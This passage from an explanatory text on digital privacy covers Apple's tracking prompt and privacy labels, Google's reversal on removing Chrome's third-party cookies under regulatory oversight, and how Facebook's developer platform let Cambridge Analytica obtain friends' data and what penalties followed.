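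The prompt therefore did what Apple had promised about the identifier for people who refused, but it did not remove the companies that had been collecting it. The rise in tracking domains is weak evidence that tracking increased, because Google had moved some of its services to new domains. But companies could still recognise a device by combining its internet address with details such as its model and software version.

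Nine apps obtained a shared identifier from Umeng, a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba. Umeng appeared to calculate the identifier from details of the phone, which Apple's rules forbid. The researchers told Apple in November 2021, but when they checked again in February 2022, some apps still received the identifier. Others had added encryption, so outsiders could not see what they were exchanging.

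Apple also introduced labels on which developers declare what data their apps collect. About 22% of the apps were labelled as collecting none, yet 80% of these contained a tracking library and 69% contacted a known tracking domain as soon as they were opened. Many developers do not know everything their libraries collect, so a false label is not always a lie, but it still misleads users who rely on it.

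Apple's definition of tracking covers combining data from different companies, so it largely leaves out what Apple learns from its own App Store. The researchers found that iPhones sent Apple the device's serial number and other permanent identifiers, which ordinary apps could not read. Apple says that when it uses people's App Store activity to target ads, it targets only groups of at least 5,000 people. Early reports suggested that Apple's share of advertising had tripled after the change.

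### Why Chrome kept third-party cookies

In January 2020 Google announced in *Building a more private web*, a post on its Chromium Blog, that it planned to remove third-party cookies from its Chrome browser within two years, saying that users were demanding more privacy. Apple's Safari and Mozilla's Firefox were already restricting these cookies by default. Google, which earns most of its money from ads, wanted new tools to replace them first. With one tool, the browser would work out a few of the user's interests and share only those. With another, the browser would run the ad auction, so that the list of sites a person had visited stayed on their computer.

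Google owned both the leading browser and a large advertising business. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2025) feared that the change would stop rival advertising companies from following people while leaving Google able to do so. Google could still learn a great deal about people from their use of its own services, such as search and YouTube. The replacement tools would also have moved important parts of the advertising market into Chrome, where rivals could not see how they worked. The CMA was also concerned that Chrome users would have too little choice about how their data was used for advertising.

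In February 2022 Google made binding commitments to consult other companies, avoid favouring its own advertising business and limit its use of personal data once the cookies were gone. It also agreed to involve the CMA and the UK's privacy regulator in designing the tools. But in July 2024 it dropped its plan to remove the cookies and instead proposed a prompt that would let users choose, somewhat like Apple's. In April 2025 it dropped the prompt too. On 17 October 2025 it announced it was retiring several of the tools, and the CMA released it from the commitments the same day.

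The reversal had several causes. The CMA's oversight prevented Google from removing the cookies quickly, although the CMA never ordered Google to keep them. Tests also showed that publishers earned materially less with the new tools than with cookies, and fewer than 20% of sites had adopted the auction tool by 2025. Google had to satisfy a competition regulator, a privacy regulator and its advertising customers, and keeping the cookies avoided most of the conflict with two of them.

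AdExchanger's *The CMA Wants Updated Privacy Sandbox Commitments From Google By Next Month* reports that the privacy regulator was "disappointed". In MediaPost's *Google 'Released' From CMA Privacy Sandbox Commitments*, Movement for an Open Web, which had opposed the plan, called the outcome a victory and Google's privacy claims "bogus". Yet all 15 organisations that responded to the CMA's consultation opposed releasing Google from its commitments, partly because they feared it might change its mind again.

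Both regulators had reasonable concerns. Removing third-party cookies would have reduced the number of companies tracking each person, but it would have left a larger share of the remaining data with one company that already had a lot of information about them. Keeping the cookies preserves competition between advertisers, partly by letting all of them track people.

### What advertising pays for

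Advertising lets people read news, search the web and use maps without paying, including those who could not afford a subscription. Advertising networks argue that tracking makes this exchange better for users by showing them ads that interest them. The CMA worried that removing the cookies would reduce newspapers' income and therefore people's choice of news, according to Competition Policy International's *UK Google Settle On Privacy Sandbox Commitments*. Kollnig and colleagues write that if Apple's rules lead more apps to charge, poorer users will suffer most.

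These are good arguments for advertising but weaker ones for tracking, because ads can be matched to content instead of to people. A running magazine can show ads for shoes without knowing who its readers are, and ChatGPT can choose an ad from the current chat alone. Such ads earn less than ads based on tracking, though how much less is disputed.

The tests of Google's tools probably overstate how much income publishers would lose if nobody could track users, because advertisers can shift their spending to visitors who still have cookies. After Apple introduced its prompt, for example, many marketing companies reportedly moved spending from iPhones to Android phones. If every browser and phone had restricted tracking at once, advertisers would have had fewer places to move their spending. Some of the money might still have gone to large companies with their own data on users, so small publishers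 could have lost income even if total spending stayed the same.

### Law, platform owners and users

A 2009 European directive required consent for most of this tracking long before Apple did. The GDPR set stricter conditions for consent from May 2018, but many apps tracked people without asking. Kollnig and colleagues find it worrying that a few changes by one company seem to have done more for privacy in apps than years of work by regulators. They blame weak enforcement. Apple could withhold the identifier from every app with a software update, whereas a regulator has to investigate companies one at a time.

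In the United States, the threat of regulation led advertising networks to draw up their own principles around 2000. Competition law later had a large effect on Chrome, though it was not a privacy measure.

Platform owners made most of the decisions that changed what companies could collect. Netscape created the cookie, and other browser makers left third-party cookies on. Apple and Google put advertising identifiers on phones, and Apple later restricted its own. Platform owners can act quickly, but Apple and Google also sell ads, so their privacy rules affect their competitors.

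Users had less influence when they had to find a setting or interpret a list of permissions. Far more refused tracking when Apple asked one clear question and let them keep using the app. The low numbers in the earlier studies are therefore poor evidence that people did not care about privacy.

Public criticism has also changed some companies' behaviour. After a 2014 study exposed canvas fingerprinting, the best-known trackers largely stopped using it. Englehardt and Narayanan found that by 2016 many more domains were using it, most of them run by obscure companies with less reputation to protect.

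## Facebook's developer platform and Cambridge Analytica

Facebook already had its users' real names, birthdays and lists of friends, whereas web trackers often had to work out who a visitor was. In 2007, Facebook began letting outside developers build apps that used this information. In 2014, a personality quiz collected data about tens of millions of people, most of whom had never taken the quiz.

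### What developers and Facebook gained

Facebook launched its platform on 24 May 2007 in front of more than 750 developers and business partners (Facebook, 2007). Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, told them that social networks had been "closed platforms" until then. An app could now appear in a user's profile and news feed, where friends would see it and might install it too. Facebook told developers that they could reach millions of people this way and earn money from ads on their own app pages. By July 2008, more than 400,000 developers and entrepreneurs from 160 countries had signed up, according to Facebook (2008).

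Facebook got games, quizzes and other features without having to build them, and these gave people more reasons to visit the site. It earned money by using what it knew about people to sell ads. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019), ads brought in substantially all of Facebook's $55.8 billion revenue in 2018. Developers also bought ads from Facebook, and some offered it data in return.

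Many useful apps needed information about a user's friends. A birthday calendar, for example, is not much use without their birthdays.

### One person's consent, another person's data

Developers obtained this information through the Graph API, an interface that let their software request data from Facebook. The Department of Justice dates the API's first version to April 2010, but *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (2018), a report by the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), dates it to 2008.

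Suppose Anna installs an app and Ben is her Facebook friend. Facebook shows Anna a list of the data the app requests, and she accepts. The app can then request Ben's birthday, home town, work history, photos and "likes" (pages he has marked as liked), and Facebook sends them without asking him.

Even if Ben let only friends see his profile, that setting did not apply to Anna's apps. To keep those apps from getting his information, he had to find a separate page about apps and change a setting called "Apps others use". By default, it shared everything except his religious and political views and whether he was interested in men or women. Someone who never used apps had little reason to open that page, and the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that very few people changed the setting.

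Facebook treated Anna's consent as if it were Ben's when it sent his birthday, along with dozens of other details, to a company he might never have heard of. Anna already knew the birthday and was arguably free to type it into a calendar herself, but Ben had shared it with her, not with the company. Similarly, an AI user who connects a mailbox exposes the people who wrote to them.

### From a personality quiz to voter records

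Cambridge Analytica profiled voters for political campaigns. In late 2013 or early 2014 it learned of research at the University of Cambridge showing that people's Facebook likes could predict their personality. *Opinion of the Commission*, by Noah Phillips, then a member of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), describes how the company used this idea. The FTC accepted the facts as undisputed because Cambridge Analytica, by then bankrupt, never answered the charges. No court tested these facts, but evidence that the ICO seized from the company supports the main points.

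Cambridge Analytica first approached David Stillwell, an academic whose quiz had collected a large set of Facebook data. According to the ICO, he refused because of data protection concerns. Another Cambridge academic, Aleksandr Kogan, agreed to help. He already had a Facebook app, which was valuable because Facebook had just announced that new apps could not collect data about users' friends, while existing apps could continue for a year.

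Kogan set up a company called Global Science Research (GSR), which signed a contract with Cambridge Analytica's British affiliate on 4 June 2014. He turned his app into a quiz, later known as "thisisyourdigitallife", and the project then worked like this:

1. A survey company recruited Americans to take the quiz and paid each of them a few dollars at most.
2. The quiz asked for permission to download their Facebook data. Half of them refused at first, so the organisers added a promise not to download "your name or any other identifiable information". This was false, because the app collected each person's Facebook ID, a unique number that leads to their profile.
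3. The app also collected the names, genders, birth dates, cities and likes of their friends.
4. Kogan used the participants' answers and likes to train a program that estimated personality from likes alone. It could then score friends who had not answered any questions. He generally wanted at least ten likes before he trusted a score.
5. GSR matched these people to American voter records and sent the records back with the personality scores.

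The first contract covered 11 states, and a second in January 2015 added the other 39. In May 2015 GSR also handed over the Facebook data it had used to train the program. Cambridge Analytica and its affiliate paid more than $500,000 to run the app and analyse the results, and received data on about 30 million American voters.

### What a ratio of 290 to 1 means

In a letter to Parliament that closed its investigation, ICO (2020) reported that about 300,000 people worldwide had used the app. It also gave Facebook's estimate that the app had collected data about as many as 87 million people:

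87,000,000 ÷ 300,000 = 290

Each person who installed the app may therefore have exposed about 290 people on average, including themselves. The average installer probably had more friends than that, because the estimate counts a friend shared by several installers only once.

The 87 million figure is also a maximum. TechRadar's *Cambridge Analytica may actually have data on 87 million users, says Facebook* quotes the company as saying that it did not know "exactly how many people were impacted". The FTC gives lower figures of 250,000 to 270,000 American users of the app and 50 to 65 million friends, or roughly 185 to 260 friends for each user. This ratio does not show how many people's data reached Cambridge Analytica. The 30 million voters come to about 100 for each person who installed the app.

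One user's consent could give the app access to data about many other people. By one of Facebook's counts, only 1,040 people in the UK used the app, but it collected data about at least 1 million people there. Many of them were probably friends of app users in other countries.

### Warnings, restrictions and penalties

By the time Kogan signed the contract, regulators had raised concerns about friends' data, and Facebook had decided to restrict access to it.

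| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2011–2012 | Ireland's data protection regulator audits Facebook and raises concerns about users' control over friends' data |
| August 2012 | The first FTC order against Facebook becomes final |
| August 2013 | By this date, Facebook has decided internally to end apps' access to friends' data |
| April 2014 | Facebook announces the change and gives existing apps another year |
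| April 2015 | Most existing apps lose access to friends' data |
| December 2015 | News reports describe Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data, and Facebook demands its deletion |
| March 2018 | The New York Times and The Observer publish their investigations |
| October 2018 | ICO fines Facebook £500,000 |
| July 2019 | The FTC announces a $5 billion penalty |

The FTC's first case concerned people like Ben, who had limited their information to friends without knowing that their friends' apps could also receive it. The FTC's order barred Facebook from misleading users about how much control they had. Facebook added a warning to its privacy page that friends could share information with apps, but the Department of Justice alleged that Facebook removed it about four months after the order took effect.

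Facebook settled the complaint, so no court ruled on these or its other allegations, but many of them rely on the company's own documents. In September 2013 Facebook checked a group of apps and found that one had made more than 450 million requests for data in 30 days, about 33 per monthly user. An employee wrote that "we are giving out a lot here for no obvious reason".

Facebook also weighed privacy against income. In 2013 it considered cutting off apps that spent less than $250,000 on its mobile ads, while asking those that spent more to confirm that they needed the data. When it closed general access to the data in April 2015, it privately let more than two dozen developers keep their access, a few of them until June 2018.

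ICO's £500,000 fine was the largest that British law allowed at the time of the events. Facebook could not escape it by pointing out that Kogan's app had broken its rules, as Edwin Coe's *The long arm of data privacy* explains. The FTC called its own penalty the largest any company had ever paid for violating consumers' privacy, and it also imposed a new 20-year order. The penalty was still only about 33 days of Facebook's 2018 revenue:

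$5 billion ÷ $55.8 billion × 365 ≈ 33

It also covered much more than the quiz, including how Facebook described its settings to users and how it used phone numbers for advertising after people had provided them for security.

### Why a contract could not control the copies

Facebook's rules restricted what developers could do with data and forbade them from passing it to advertising networks or data brokers. Developers accepted these rules by ticking a box. According to the Department of Justice, Facebook generally did not vet the developers first. It used software to check that each app linked to a privacy policy, but did not check whether the policy followed its rules.

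When an app requested data, Facebook sent a copy to the developer. Facebook could refuse later requests, but it could not see, change or erase what was already on someone else's computer. If the developer passed the data on, the new holder might never have agreed to Facebook's rules. Facebook had also kept poor records, so when it investigated in 2018 it could not work out where most of the data had gone.

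Facebook's attempt to get the quiz data deleted shows that a promise did little to ensure deletion. Facebook demanded the deletion in December 2015, and Cambridge Analytica's staff searched their servers for the data in early 2016. It was April 2017 before the company's chief executive, Alexander Nix, signed a certificate stating that it had permanently destroyed all the data. The ICO found that employees had deleted more of the data around that time, but that staff were confused about whether the deletion had worked.

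Kogan and GSR had also shared data with another company and with people at two universities, and investigators found some of it in personal Gmail accounts. In December 2019, the FTC concluded that people or organisations still held the data or models based on it (Hunton's *FTC Issues Final Order in Cambridge Analytica Case* gives the date).

Models and scores can also outlast the data used to make them. A company that erases a list of likes may keep the personality scores it calculated from them, or a program that can score new people. The FTC's settlements with Kogan and Nix therefore required them to destroy both the data and the algorithms derived from it.

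A contract can still deter honest companies and give a platform grounds to sue dishonest ones. But the platform has to discover the violation and want to act on it. The Department of Justice alleged that Facebook considered a developer's financial value when deciding how quickly and severely to punish violations. This fits Anderson's argument about incentives, because Facebook would have lost income by enforcing its rules strictly, while users bore much of the harm when it did not. The technical restriction of 2015 was more reliable than a contract for the apps it covered, because developers who never received the data could not copy or resell it.

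### A proven breach and an unproven effect on votes

The evidence of a privacy breach is strong. The ICO concluded that Cambridge Analytica had processed people's data unlawfully and without valid consent, and would have fined the company heavily if it had still been trading. The FTC found that the quiz had deceived the people who took it. Neither finding depends on whether any advertisement worked. Under contextual integrity, the breach occurred when likes that people had shared with friends went to a political consultancy.

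The claim that the data changed votes needs much more evidence. It is true only if Cambridge Analytica's predictions were reasonably accurate, a campaign used them, and the resulting ads persuaded people who would otherwise have voted differently or stayed at home.

The ICO found reasons to doubt the predictions. The models had some success with people whose data had helped train them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Cambridge Analytica mainly used widely available software, and some of its staff were sceptical of the results. The company claimed in its marketing to have more than 5,000 pieces of information on each of 230 million American adults, which the ICO thought might have been an exaggeration. It had also bought voter and consumer records elsewhere, so even if its ads worked, it would be hard to say how much the Facebook data contributed.

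The ICO also became more cautious about how Cambridge Analytica had used the data. In 2018 it reported that the company had used some of the data to target voters in the 2016 US presidential campaign. In its 2020 letter, it described this use as suspected and said the evidence did not show whether any specific part of a campaign had used specific data from the quiz.

The evidence for an effect on Britain's 2016 referendum on EU membership is weaker still. DW's *Facebook says more users suffered data breaches* (2018) reported that the firm had used the data to try to influence elections in the US and the UK. But the ICO later concluded that the data from Kogan could not have been used in the referendum, because the data he shared with the firm was about American voters.

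*ICO Report on its Investigation into the Use of Data Analytics* (2018), an article from the Society for Computers and Law, quotes Elizabeth Denham, then the UK Information Commissioner, as writing that "we may never know" whether voters were unknowingly influenced. Her office was investigating how organisations handled data and did not run experiments on persuasion, so its findings do not prove that the ads had no effect, but they give little support to claims that the quiz decided an election.

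### The cost to developers and researchers

Facebook tightened its rules again after the 2018 disclosures. Its chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer (2018), in *An Update on Our Plans to Restrict Data Access on Facebook*, announced nine changes, many of which affected apps that had done nothing wrong:

- Calendar and ticketing apps could no longer read the guest lists of events.
- Apps that helped people run Facebook groups lost access to the lists of members.
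- Apps that scheduled posts or answered comments for businesses now needed Facebook's approval to use its tool for public pages.
- Apps could no longer ask users for details such as their work history, relationship status or fitness activity.

Ordinary users also lost the ability to search for others by phone number or email address, which Facebook removed because outsiders had used it to collect public profiles on a large scale. Such searches had made up 7% of all searches in Bangladesh. Facebook also decided to stop apps from requesting a person's data if that person had not used them for three months. This limits how long one approval lasts, which would also help with AI connectors that change after users approve them.

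Schroepfer did not estimate what the changes would cost developers, so it is unclear how many apps closed or lost important functions. Small developers probably found it harder to adapt than large ones, which could afford to rebuild their products or could negotiate with Facebook.

The harm to researchers is also hard to measure. Until April 2018, any app could read posts and comments on public pages, which are useful for studying political debate or the spread of false stories. After that, researchers needed Facebook's permission to collect them through an app, even though they might be studying Facebook's own influence. Facebook could refuse a critic without having to show that the research put anyone's privacy at risk.

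Facebook had good reason not to trust every academic, because a university post alone was a poor guide to how someone would use their access. Kogan held such a post, and in May 2014 he asked to keep his extended access for research. Facebook turned him down because the request broke its rules, but his existing access continued and he used it for a commercial project. Stillwell, who worked in the same field at the same university, refused to share his data.

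Facebook could reduce this risk by letting approved researchers analyse data on its own computers and take away only the results. That would avoid sending out copies it could not control, but Facebook would still decide which data to offer and who could study it.
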